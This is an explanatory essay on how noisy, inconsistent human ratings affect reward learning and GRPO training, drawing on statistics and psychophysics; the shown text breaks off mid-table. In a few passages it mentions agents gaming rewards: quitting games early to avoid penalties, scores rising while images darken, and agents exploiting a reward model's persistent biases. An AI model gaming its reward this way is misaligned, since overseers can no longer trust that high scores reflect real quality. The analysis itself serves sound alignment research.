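# Noisy human judgments and the difficulty of scoring outcomes consistently

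## What is the problem with asking a person to score outcomes?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that rates how well it did. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward signals alone determine whether a decision counts as optimal, and that a system designer has to define those signals.

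A board game can be scored with a simple rule: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. Most of what people want done has no such rule. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what reward would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, and nobody has a formula for either. Hand-written substitutes tend to go wrong. Some agents have learned to quit a game early because quitting avoids its penalties. A formula can also contain details that its writer never meant as part of the goal. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on training from comparisons, gives an example in which two language models judged pairs of simulated landings against a stated goal. Their rankings agreed with the hand-written reward in essentially every pair where one craft had crashed, but in only 62 to 66 percent of pairs where one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. The paper treats the judges' preference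 in those pairs as reasonable and attributes much of the disagreement to the formula.

So designers turn to an overseer, the person or team whose judgment supplies the training signal. In the simplest arrangement, which some early methods roughly followed, the overseer looks at each action and types in a reward. In another line of work, which two groups started independently in 2011, people say which of two behaviors they prefer. Many later systems use a reward model, which learns from a stock of human judgments to predict the score or choice a person would give, and then produces the rewards during the agent's training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed this as a general research direction for building agents that act on their users' intentions. A reward model saves labor because the overseer needs to judge only some of the agent's attempts. But its only standard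 comes from the overseer's judgments, so if those are inconsistent, it has nothing better to learn from.

An overseer can give an absolute rating, which scores one item on its own (such as 70 out of 100), or a comparison, which judges which of two items is better and sometimes by how much. Feedback is ordinal if it gives only an order and cardinal if it gives amounts. The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose outcomes A, B and C run from best to worst. The scores 10, 9 and 0 fit that order, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Under the first set of scores, getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C (9 against an average of 5). Under the second set, it is worse (1 against 5). Two overseers who rank all outcomes identically can therefore want an agent to make opposite choices when it faces risk.

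A utility function gives every outcome a number, with better outcomes always getting higher numbers. An overseer who had one in writing, with the amounts right, could use it as the reward, and the difficulty of scoring outcomes would mostly disappear. *Reward is not the optimization target* objects to treating reward as a kind of utility function, because utility functions express how good outcomes are relative to each other, while reward is an event in training that shapes the agent's internal workings. The essay may well be right about what a trained agent ends up pursuing, but careful scoring still matters because, on either view, an undeserved high reward strengthens whatever produced the bad action.

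### Ordering outcomes and putting numbers on them

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described the problem with human scoring in an essay called *Thoughts on reward engineering*. The essay first appeared on his blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. In January 2019 it was added to *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a sequence of essays begun in October 2018, where it opens the part on possible approaches. *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019) summarized it on 29 January 2019.

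The essay covers six difficulties that Christiano regards as relatively straightforward, including unreliable judgment. Shah adds that they are only conceptually easy and that the resulting training problems could be quite hard. Christiano simplifies the setting to a single action *a*, for which the overseer must produce a reward R(*a*). He then makes two claims that are easy to confuse.

According to Christiano, no person can judge which of two outcomes is better in a way that stays consistent across all outcomes. At best, we can hope for answers that are right when the case is obvious enough and loosely track the truth when it is complicated. Christiano also claims that giving every outcome a score, which amounts to writing down a utility function, is even harder.

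A person who cannot order outcomes consistently cannot score them consistently either, because sorting outcomes by score puts them in order. But a person might order the outcomes perfectly and still have no idea how much better one is than another. Someone who scores a hundred outcomes has in effect compared all 4,950 pairs, most of which the person never considered side by side, and a single careless score can disturb 99 of those comparisons.

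The scorer also has to predict consequences, not only judge how good they are. Nobody can wait decades to find out how an action turned out, so Christiano wants the reward to reflect the overseer's expectations about long-term consequences. The score then combines errors in predicting them with errors in valuing them. Most outcomes are also good in some respects and poor in others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method for training AI on tasks whose results no program can check. It points out that when a judge combines all the criteria into one overall verdict, a learner that receives only the verdict cannot work out which criterion earned it.

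Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) study optimization without scores, where the only information available is which of two points someone prefers. They do not assume that an underlying objective function exists, and they allow that its values may be unavailable or meaningless. This approach responds to Christiano's pessimism about scores, but not to the pessimism about whether people can order outcomes consistently. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there may be no most-preferred point.

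Christiano offers no measurements for either claim. The claim about order is easier to accept than it looks because it covers every possible outcome. It could be true even if people are consistent enough over the outcomes an agent actually produces in training. The essay does not settle the empirical question of how inconsistent people are over those outcomes.

### Scores that are both sensitive and consistent

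*Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on Christiano's blog, considers a rater who has to give each action an approval score V(*a*) between 0 and 1. Christiano imagines doing this and finds it very hard, because he has no absolute sense of how good an option is in isolation. The intuitive answer depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. An essay that seems impressive from a weak system seems poor from a strong one, so its score depends on the rater's expectations as well as on the essay itself.

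Christiano then considers what it would take to make absolute ratings work anyway. The rater would have to spread scores over the whole scale, so that any two importantly different options received clearly different scores. The scores would have to be sensitive, because an agent has no incentive to make a small improvement that leaves its score unchanged. Different judgments would also have to be extremely consistent with each other, which is in tension with the need for sensitivity.

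Suppose an agent is being trained to write summaries, and its attempts now differ only slightly in quality. A rater who scores in tenths gives them all 0.6, and training stalls because a slightly better summary gets no higher score. A rater who scores in hundredths gives one summary 0.61 and another 0.63. The agent can learn from that difference, provided that the rater applies the same standard on Friday as on Monday, and the same standard to a summary of a court ruling as to a summary of a football match. If the rater's standard drifts by 0.05 during the week, the drift is larger than the 0.02 difference between the summaries. Going back to tenths would hide most of the drift, but it would also hide the improvement.

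The lander experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows how insensitive scores can discard distinctions that the rater is able to draw. The rater was a language model, the stronger of the two in the experiment, and it gave a score of 0 to 274 descriptions of landings and a score of 9 to 731. As a result, half of the pairs its scores were supposed to order among landings from the same stage of training were ties. When the same model ranked landings, ties made up 2.7 percent. Its rankings also agreed with the reward better than its scores did, so it was not just breaking ties at random. This is one simulated task, and human raters may use a scale differently.

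Christiano says absolute ratings could work in principle if an evaluator had unlimited time to list the possible actions, study what the agent is capable of, and rate each action against that background, but this is useless for any real evaluator. In a less demanding variant, a critic makes a counterproposal to each action, and the rater adjusts the rating according to how good the counterproposal is. A similar approach is to ask for comparisons directly. The overseer supplies a function C(*a*, *a*′) between −1 and 1, positive when *a* is the better action and negative when *a*′ is, with C(*a*, *a*′) = −C(*a*′, *a*). An overseer with reliable scores could set C(*a*, *a*′) = V(*a*) − V(*a*′), but comparisons do not have to come from scores. Christiano would train on them even where they conflict, by treating two proposed actions as moves in a game. Where the size of a comparison matters, Christiano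 would express it relative to a fixed standard such as the value of a dollar.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* uses a version of this. It rewards each attempt by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against other attempts in the same group. Stretching or squeezing the judge's private scale doesn't change the reward as long as the order stays the same. An absolute score needs a scale whose numbers keep their meaning. It also gives training a fixed target, so scores can rise without any gain in quality, whereas the average win rate in a group is one half in expectation however the agent changes.

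### Why obvious cases come out right

Errors in judgment can be noise, which varies unpredictably from one judgment to the next, or bias, which leans the same way each time. Reinforcement learning can tolerate a good deal of noise. If the errors average out to zero, better actions still receive higher rewards on average, so the agent learns the right thing, though slowly, whereas bias changes what it learns.

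The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a mathematical model of noisy comparison in 1927. Each item has a true quality *q*. Whenever a person considers the item, the person perceives *q* plus a random error, and then chooses whichever item seems better at that moment. Assume that the errors on the two items are independent, that they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that each has standard deviation *s*, a measure of the typical size of an error. The variances add, *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*², so the perceived difference between A and B varies around the true gap with standard deviation *s*√2. The probability that the person chooses A is

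P(A over B) = Φ( (*q*A − *q*B) / (*s*√2) )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With a true gap of 3*s* this is Φ(2.12), and the person picks the better item about 98 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.3*s* it is Φ(0.21), about 58 percent, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952, and current work on reward models leans on it heavily. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a hidden score *r* and sets

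P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal scores give one half, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 4 gives 98 percent. The analysis in *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses this logistic curve with an added multiplier that sets how sharply choices respond to a gap in quality. The same curve follows from Thurstone's story if one swaps the normal errors for errors from a slightly lopsided distribution, the Gumbel. With the same standard deviation *s* on each item, the two models can hardly be told apart:

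| True gap between the items | Better item chosen, Thurstone | Better item chosen, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*s* | 53% | 53% |
| 0.3*s* | 58% | 60% |
| 1*s* | 76% | 78% |
| 2*s* | 92% | 93% |
| 3*s* | 98% | 98% |

This reproduces Christiano's description of human judgment without assuming that people think less carefully about the hard cases. The amount of error is the same in every row, and only the gap changes. A test on easy pairs is therefore a poor guide to an overseer's reliability. Someone who gets 98 percent of the easy pairs right may get only 58 percent of the close ones right, and close pairs become more common if an agent's attempts grow more alike as it improves.

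The same formula can include a bias. Suppose the overseer favors long answers by 0.5*s*, and the worse answer is longer. At a true gap of 3*s*, the overseer still chooses correctly about 96 percent of the time. At a gap of 0.3*s*, the bias outweighs the difference in quality, and the overseer is right only 44 percent of the time. In that case, asking the question again, or asking more people with the same bias, makes a wrong majority more likely.

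Close pairs are also the most informative to ask about. A Stanford course, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, teaches that choosing informative comparisons can save 80 percent of the cost of human labeling. In the Bradley-Terry model, one answer carries *p*(1 − *p*) of information about the gap, where *p* is the probability of choosing the better item. This is about 0.24 for a gap of 0.3*s* and 0.02 for a gap of 3*s*, a twelvefold difference, because a predictable answer adds very little information. A designer who wants to use the overseer's time well will therefore ask mostly about close pairs, which the overseer gets wrong most often.

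Both formulas assume that each item has a single hidden quality, which the overseer may misperceive. Christiano doubts this assumption. Noise alone can produce an occasional cycle. If three items are equally good and each comparison is a separate coin toss, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a cycle turns up a quarter of the time. But neither formula can account for a cycle that persists over many repetitions. If people choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, both formulas must give A the highest score and C the lowest, so C can't usually beat A.

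## When does rating noise hide a real difference between two actions?

Christiano describes a bad way for an overseer to judge whether drinking one cup of coffee is good for Alice. The overseer estimates how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and how happy if she doesn't, then subtracts one number from the other. Alice's happiness in a year depends on her health, her job and whether her marriage lasts, so each estimate may be far off, and the coffee hardly affects either. The difference between the two numbers will then be almost entirely error, and the overseer may well conclude that one cup of coffee would do Alice serious harm.

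This assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If an overseer is too pessimistic about Alice's marriage by the same amount in both estimates, subtracting one from the other removes that error. To see how much error remains, we can treat each rating as Thurstone did, as a true value *q* plus an error *e*.

The difference between the ratings is the true gap, *q*A − *q*B, plus the difference between the errors. Let both errors have standard deviation *s*, and let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is ρ*s*². So

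Var(*e*A − *e*B) = *s*² + *s*² − 2ρ*s*² = 2*s*²(1 − ρ)

Thurstone's model with independent errors is the case ρ = 0. When ρ is positive, we can split each error into a part shared by both ratings, with variance ρ*s*², and a part specific to that rating, with variance (1 − ρ)*s*². Only the second part affects which action is rated higher.

Take a 100-point scale, an error of 15 points on each rating and a true gap of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 21.2 points, and the better action gets the higher rating with probability Φ(1/21.2), about 52 percent. Repeating the ratings helps, but slowly. Experimenters commonly accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and ask for an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. To meet that standard the overseer needs

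*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference) / (true gap)²

which is 7.85 × 450, or about 3,500 ratings of each action. Correlated errors bring the number down:

| How the overseer judges | Typical error in the difference | Right on one try | Needed to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ratings, ρ = 0 | 21.2 points | 52% | 3,500 ratings of each action |
| Two ratings, ρ = 0.5 | 15 points | 53% | 1,800 pairs of ratings |
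| Two ratings, ρ = 0.9 | 6.7 points | 56% | 350 pairs of ratings |
| Two ratings, ρ = 0.99 | 2.1 points | 68% | 35 pairs of ratings |
| Direct comparison, error as large as the gap | 1 point | 84% | 8 comparisons |

Subtracting two ratings would match the direct comparison only if their errors had a correlation of about 0.998. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a half-point gap takes four times as many as a one-point gap. These figures assume that each new judgment has an independent error, which isn't true of a rater who repeats the same mistake.

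An agent doesn't have to meet this standard for every pair of actions. If the same small improvement appears in thousands of different answers, a learner that generalizes can learn it from the combined evidence, which is large when ρ = 0.

### Does a direct comparison really have a smaller error?

The last row of the table assumes, as Christiano hopes, that the error in a comparison depends on the size of the difference between the actions rather than on how good each one is. This is quite plausible for the coffee. If asked directly what the coffee would change, the overseer thinks about an alert morning, perhaps a worse night's sleep, and the price, but not about the marriage, because it is the same either way. The same goes for two drafts of a summary that differ in one sentence.

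It is much less plausible for actions that are nearly equal in value but differ in many offsetting ways. Suppose Alice is choosing between two jobs that differ in city, pay, colleagues, hours and prospects. The jobs may be within a point of each other overall, but an overseer who compares them has to weigh every difference, and can get each one wrong.

In a simple model, an action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the overseer gets each weight wrong by a random amount with standard deviation *d*. The error in a comparison is then the sum, over features, of the weight error times the difference in that feature, and its variance is *d*² times the sum of the squared differences. Advantages that offset each other in the total value therefore still add to the error. Suppose every true weight is 1 and *d* is 0.2. If two actions differ by 1 point on a single feature, the typical error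 is 0.2 points and the overseer is almost always right. If one action leads by 10 points on each of five features and trails by 9.8 on each of five others, the gap is still 1 point, but the typical error is 6.3 points. Detecting the gap would take about 310 comparisons, nearly as many as the 350 pairs of ratings needed with ρ = 0.9.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) builds a theory on this idea and tests it. In its model, two options are easier to compare when the gap in their value is large relative to the feature-by-feature distance between them. In one example, a phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to choose over one at $10.95 and $4.45, because it costs only five cents more a month and saves a dollar on every gigabyte. A plan at $32 and $1.60 is hard to compare with the $10.95 plan, because the customer has to weigh a higher monthly fee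 against cheaper data.

In large sets of choices between goods with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates, people who faced the same problem again were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when the tradeoffs were most difficult than when they were easiest. Closeness in value did not fully explain this difference. So the gap in value between two options is not enough to predict the error, and Christiano's hope holds only for some pairs. The experiments did not involve judging an AI system's work, although two long answers to the same question also often differ in several ways at once.

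The overseer may also fail to notice the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes comparisons by people who attend to only part of what they are shown. When attention is low, the information in each answer grows with the square of the rater's attention, so a rater who gives half as much attention must make about four times as many comparisons to supply the same information. The paper adds that differences relevant to safety may be hard for people to detect. A single wrong dose in a long medical answer greatly changes the answer's value, but a hurried rater may miss it. The overseer can therefore hope to need just eight comparisons only when the two actions share most of their consequences and the remaining difference is easy to see.

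### What noise does to learning

Language models that learn from rewards usually learn by a policy gradient. The agent samples an action, and the training procedure nudges the agent's parameters in the direction that makes this action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Call that direction *g*, and suppose the reward is a rating *q* + *e* instead of the true value *q*. The average nudge is

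E[(*q* + *e*)*g*] = E[*qg*] + E[*eg*]

If the error averages zero whichever action the agent took, the last term vanishes, which is why unbiased noise only slows learning down.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions worth 70.5 and 69.5 points, at first with equal probability. Its only parameter is the log-odds of the better action, which rises by half the reward when the agent samples that action and falls by half the reward when it samples the other. The average update is 0.25, while individual updates are around +35 or −35. If the parameter stays fixed while the updates accumulate, detecting the drift by the standard used above takes about 160,000 samples. Subtracting 70 from every reward first leaves the average update at 0.25 but reduces the standard deviation of individual updates to 7.5, so about 7,100 samples are enough. This baseline removes the variation caused by the large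 value the two actions share, and the agent then needs about 3,500 ratings of each action, the same number as an overseer with a table of ratings.

Current methods often take the baseline from a group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent produces several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one generous rater scored the whole group and raised every score equally, the subtraction removes that bias. It removes little of the error specific to each answer. In a group of 16, independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points still have a standard deviation of about 14.5 afterward, because the subtraction removes only one sixteenth of their variance. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the result, called the advantage, determines how strongly each answer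 is reinforced.

Several experiments have tested whether noise merely slows this kind of training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small language model to write Python programs and corrupted the pass-or-fail grades on purpose. They summarize a grader by *J*, the share of correct programs it passes minus the share of wrong programs it passes. A perfect grader has *J* = 1 and a coin toss has *J* = 0. With random flips of this kind, the expected reward of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by exactly *J*, so the noise shrinks the difference without reversing it as long as *J* is positive. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of new problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the training data the results were:

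| Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | *J* | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | +8.0 points |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | +5.8 points |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | +3.2 points |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | +1.8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.6 points |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −12.6 points |

The model still learned something from a grader that rejected 70 percent of the correct programs, but it lost almost all of its ability when trained with a grader slightly worse than chance. The paper's theory predicts that every run with positive *J* would eventually reach the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to show this. After two passes, the noisier runs had lower accuracy.

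*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend films, books or music and learn from real people's replies to requests on Reddit. On average, 5.3 people answered each film request, but the standard method rewarded a list of titles according to the suggestions of one of them, chosen at random. For films, the choice of person accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. The reward had a standard deviation of 0.175 across people and only 0.022 across lists. In 55 percent of comparisons, all eight lists being compared got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from.

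Li and colleagues prove that, at a fixed scale, averaging the reward over everyone who answered leaves the expected update unchanged and can only lower its variance. In practice, they use a slightly different method, which rewards any title that anyone suggested. This method took 25 to 53 percent as many steps to reach the score that the old method had after 2,000. When both methods ran until neither improved, their final scores were mostly close, as one would expect if the random choice of person had mainly slowed learning. However, these people differed in their tastes, which is not quite the same as an overseer misjudging quality.

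### Errors that a whole group shares

The formula with ρ suggests that shared errors do less harm than independent ones of the same size. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested both kinds in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using programming problems with three unit tests each. They flipped test results 10 percent of the time, either for single answers or for all the answers in a group at once. Without noise, the main model's final score was 0.884. When the whole group shared the flips, it was 0.883 if they flipped all the tests together and 0.881 if they flipped tests one at a time. When the flips hit answers separately, it was 0.863 or 0.852.

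Flipping every result in a group reverses its ranking, unlike the shared offset in the coffee example, which cancels in the subtraction. But at a rate *p* this happens in only a fraction *p* of the groups, and the others keep their ranking. The average advantage is therefore (1 − *p*) times the true one minus *p* times the true one, which is (1 − 2*p*) times the true one, or 80 percent of it at *p* = 0.1. Separate flips change the order inside many more groups. The error rate was the same in all of these runs, so a designer can't predict from a grader's accuracy alone how well an agent will learn from it.

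With flips of whole groups, the average score stayed within 1 point of noise-free training up to an error rate of 20 percent. But the test had only 90 problems, and the 95 percent interval at that rate ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Most of the comparisons between kinds of noise also had only one or two runs each.

For human raters, this is a reason to have one person rate all the answers in a group in one sitting. If 16 people each rate one answer from a group of 16, differences in their strictness add an independent error to each score.

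### Dividing by the spread

Unbiased noise leaves the expected direction unchanged when an average is subtracted from the rewards, but this argument doesn't extend to dividing by the group's standard deviation, which includes the noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus noise with variance τ², so the group's variance is about Var(true values) + τ². Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total weight, whether its answers differ in true value or only in noise.

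Suppose the rating error has a standard deviation of 15 points on every prompt. On one prompt, the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 30 points, so their ratings have a standard deviation of 33.5. On another, the answers are equally good, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 15, all of it error. Before the ratings are divided by their standard deviation, the second prompt moves the agent less than half as strongly as the first. Afterwards it moves the agent just as strongly, even though its ratings differ only because of error. In the paper's experiments with scores from a reward model, dropping the division during training raised the share of wins against a reference model on one benchmark from 57.0 to 61.2 percent, as judged by a language model. On mathematics problems with exact grades, the division made little difference.

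The effect is worst where scores cluster tightly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that reward models for images give nearly identical scores to similar pictures, and that dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage". With one reward model, the scores kept rising while the pictures grew unnaturally dark. They instead use win rates within the group as rewards, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* does, which spreads the rewards out. But coin tosses between identical pictures would also produce winners and losers, so this helps only if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores.

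*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a general relation in which, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in a normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward within the prompt. Halving that variance doubles the minimum error. It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that with pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation in a group of 16 with mixed results is always between 0.24 and 0.5, so prompts differ in weight by about a factor of two at most. Continuous scores have no such minimum, but in simulated control tasks the paper found that dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference, except in one task where it did worse.

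An error of 15 points in raw human ratings keeps the standard deviation of a group near 15 or above, even when the answers are similar. Scores from a reward model have no such minimum, because a trained model tends to give similar answers similar scores.

Noise can also change where training ends up. Designers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with this penalty and a grader that is better than chance, wrong grades lead to a final success rate higher than the original model's but strictly lower than the one clean grades would give. The noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance closer to the original model. Rad and colleagues could make a much more optimistic prediction because they had set the penalty to zero in their experiments. Noisy ratings can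 have the same effect as wrong grades. If the true spread of a group's scores is 3 points and the rating error is 15, GRPO divides by 15.3 instead of 3, which shrinks the real differences to about a fifth of their noise-free size.

### Errors that come back

In most of these experiments, the experimenters drew the noise afresh each time, but real mistakes often repeat. If an answer key lists the wrong solution to a problem, the agent earns a reward for that solution every time the problem comes up, and further training only makes the agent better at producing it. Such mistakes bias the reward for each affected problem, even if they look random across the whole set.

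Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged earlier reports that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They checked a data set that was supposed to contain only wrong answers and found that at least 16 percent were correct. With these removed, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests than a model trained on correct ones. They also studied real human errors in a data set for turning plain English questions into database queries, where they had to correct 372 of 600 sampled examples. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5 to 12 percent lower than training on the corrected ones. In their mathematics experiments, methods designed to correct for noise did no better than ordinary GRPO. Some of those methods assume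 that errors are independent and occur at a known rate, but the errors in these experiments depended on the question.

This is compatible with the results of Plesner and colleagues, who drew new errors at every encounter and say that their results do not cover persistent blind spots. But errors in human judgment are probably closer to the persistent kind. When a reward model learns from a fixed set of ratings, some of the raters' noise averages out, and the rest becomes part of the model, which then gives the same answer the same mistaken score every time. The agent can learn to exploit this bias in the reward.

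### Picking the best-rated candidate

The harm from rating noise is easiest to see when someone rates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the error in its rating happened to favor it. If the errors are larger than the real differences between candidates, luck usually determines which one is kept.

Suppose 16 candidates have true values with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 15. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would gain 3 × 1.77, or 5.3 points, over picking at random. The ratings have a standard deviation of √(3² + 15²) = 15.3, so the top-rated candidate's rating is on average about 27 points above the mean. But true differences account for only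 9/234 of the variance in the ratings, just under 4 percent, and on average only that fraction of the 27-point lead reflects a higher true value. The expected true gain is about 1.0 point, and in roughly 36 percent of cases the top-rated candidate is worse than the average candidate.

Shared errors don't affect this choice, because they raise or lower all the candidates' ratings together. If nine tenths of the error variance is common to all 16, each candidate's own error is only 4.7 points, and the expected gain rises to 2.8 points. Rating more candidates also raises the true gain, though slowly. With 1,000 candidates and fully independent errors, the true gain is about 1.9 points, but the winner's rating is nearly 50 points above average, so the overseer would greatly overestimate the improvement.

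Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, they scored them on a small set of test items, and the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. They also scored the versions on 600 separate items to estimate their true quality. With 16 test items, the winner's real lead over the other versions was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. By the end of a run, the instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 items than on the 600 separate items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

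Keeping whatever scores higher makes the problem worse when most proposals are harmful, as they were here after the first round. If a proposal is truly 15 points worse than what it would replace, and the measured difference has a standard error of 15 points, the proposal will look better about 16 percent of the time. In those cases it appears to be better by 8 points on average, and the overseer adopts it.

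## Why do people's scores shift between occasions, raters and contexts?

A rater may score the same answer 70 on Monday and 55 on Friday because they are tired, have just read something excellent, or never had a fixed idea of what 70 means. Psychologists have studied such shifts since at least the 1930s, often with simple things such as tones and flavors. Because the experimenter knows a tone's exact pitch, they can tell when a change in the answer comes from the listener rather than the tone.

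### How many levels can people identify?

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments on absolute identification, in which people hear or see one item at a time and say where it falls on a scale. In one experiment, listeners identified each tone by its assigned number. They never confused tones in sets of two or three and rarely did in sets of four. With five or more tones, they made frequent mistakes, even though the experimenter told them the right answer after every attempt.

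Miller measured in bits how much information the answers gave about the tones. Each bit doubles the number of equally likely options that can be told apart, so *b* bits distinguish 2^*b* options. For pitch, the total leveled off at about 2.5 bits, or six tones, however many tones the set contained. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for saltiness. Across all the simple qualities Miller could find, the limit averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels, and ranged from 3 to 15 levels. People with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 tones, an exception Miller could not explain.

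A finer scale did not raise the limit. Observers in an experiment judged the position of a pointer between two marks. In one version they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they chose only among the positions that occurred. Their answers carried about 3.25 bits either way, enough to distinguish nine or ten positions. Spacing the items further apart didn't help much either. Miller reports that the range of the tones could change by a factor of 20 with little effect. So a 100-point scale for a single quality gives raters many more numbers than they can use reliably.

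Items that differ in several ways are easier to identify. When tones varied in six respects at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 kinds of tone. But that is only 1.2 bits per respect, or between two and three levels, so they judged each respect more crudely than when it varied alone. An overseer can likewise recognize far more than seven kinds of answer, but may still place answers only roughly on a scale of accuracy or clarity. The limit applies to identification without mistakes, so the average scores of many raters may separate two items even if no single rater can do so reliably.

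Miller listed relative judgment as one of the main ways around the limit. People can tell two items apart when the difference is far too small for them to identify either item alone.

### Judging each item against the last one

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that people identify tones without relying on a lasting memory of absolute levels. On their account, a listener judges how far the current tone is from the previous one, then adds that difference to the correct answer for the previous tone. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps higher, the listener says 6.

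In their first experiment, 120 students identified tones from sets of 6, 8 or 10 and saw the right answer after each attempt. Their responses carried only 1.26 to 1.52 bits of information, equivalent to identifying fewer than three tones perfectly, and doubling the spacing between tones made only a small difference. Yet the students mistook the direction of change from one tone to the next in 1.2 percent of their responses. In the sets of 10, they were right more than 98 percent of the time when the same tone came twice in a row.

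Recent items also bias the answers. People's answers lean toward the item just before and, more weakly, away from the items before that. Stewart and colleagues explain both effects by supposing that the listener mixes up the current step with earlier ones. Write *S*₀ for the current tone's true place on the scale, *S*₁ for the previous tone's, and so on, and let α and β be the shares of the two preceding steps that leak in. Leaving out random error, the answer is

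*S*₁ + (*S*₀ − *S*₁) + α(*S*₁ − *S*₂) + β(*S*₂ − *S*₃) = *S*₀ + α*S*₁ − (α − β)*S*₂ − β*S*₃

The previous tone has a plus sign, so it pulls the answer toward itself. If the more recent step influences the answer more, α is larger than β, and the earlier tones push the answer away from them.

Their second experiment tested the theory by occasionally giving false feedback. On 5 percent of trials, 19 students saw a "right answer" that was one place off. Their next answer shifted in the same direction by 0.57 of a place on average, less than the full place the theory predicts. Stewart and colleagues suggest the shift was smaller because people also remember something of the tone before last. The shift occurred even when a student's wrong answer matched the false feedback and so appeared correct. This counts against the idea that students simply readjusted their scale after being told they were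 wrong.

People who rate essays or AI outputs usually have no correct answer to use as a reference. Stewart and colleagues assume that people in this situation treat their own last answer as correct. In their simulation of 10 tones, doing so reduced the information in the answers from 1.23 to 0.73 bits. If raters work this way, a mistake in one score carries over into the next, and a rater's standard can drift during a long session without the rater noticing.

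Other psychologists dispute the theory. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that it cannot predict how long people take to answer. They also found that accuracy rises after a large jump between items, which the theory seemed unable to explain without making its other predictions worse. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the theory predicts the rise but underestimates it. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports evidence from two later experiments against relative judgment as the explanation. Stewart and colleagues themselves mention studies in which one day's loudness judgments were biased toward the previous day's scale, so some memory of absolute levels must last overnight.

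These objections concern how people arrive at their answers, but the influence of recent items on those answers is much less controversial. Every identification experiment Stewart and colleagues knew of that had looked for this influence found it, except where people made no errors. The same researchers found strong effects of this kind in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, where people only had to sort items into categories. Replacing a 100-point scale with "good" and "bad" may therefore not fix the problem for borderline items.

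### The same item in different company

A rater's score also depends on the whole set of items being considered. Allen Parducci explains this with range-frequency theory. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, he describes a rating as a weighted average of two proportions. The first is how far the item lies along the range from the lowest item in the set to the highest, and the second is the share of items in the set that fall below it.

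Suppose a rater gives both proportions equal weight and scores from 0 to 100. An answer with a true quality of 50 appears in three different sets:

| Quality of the answers in the set | Position of the 50 in the range | Share of the other answers below it | Its rating |
|---|---|---|---|
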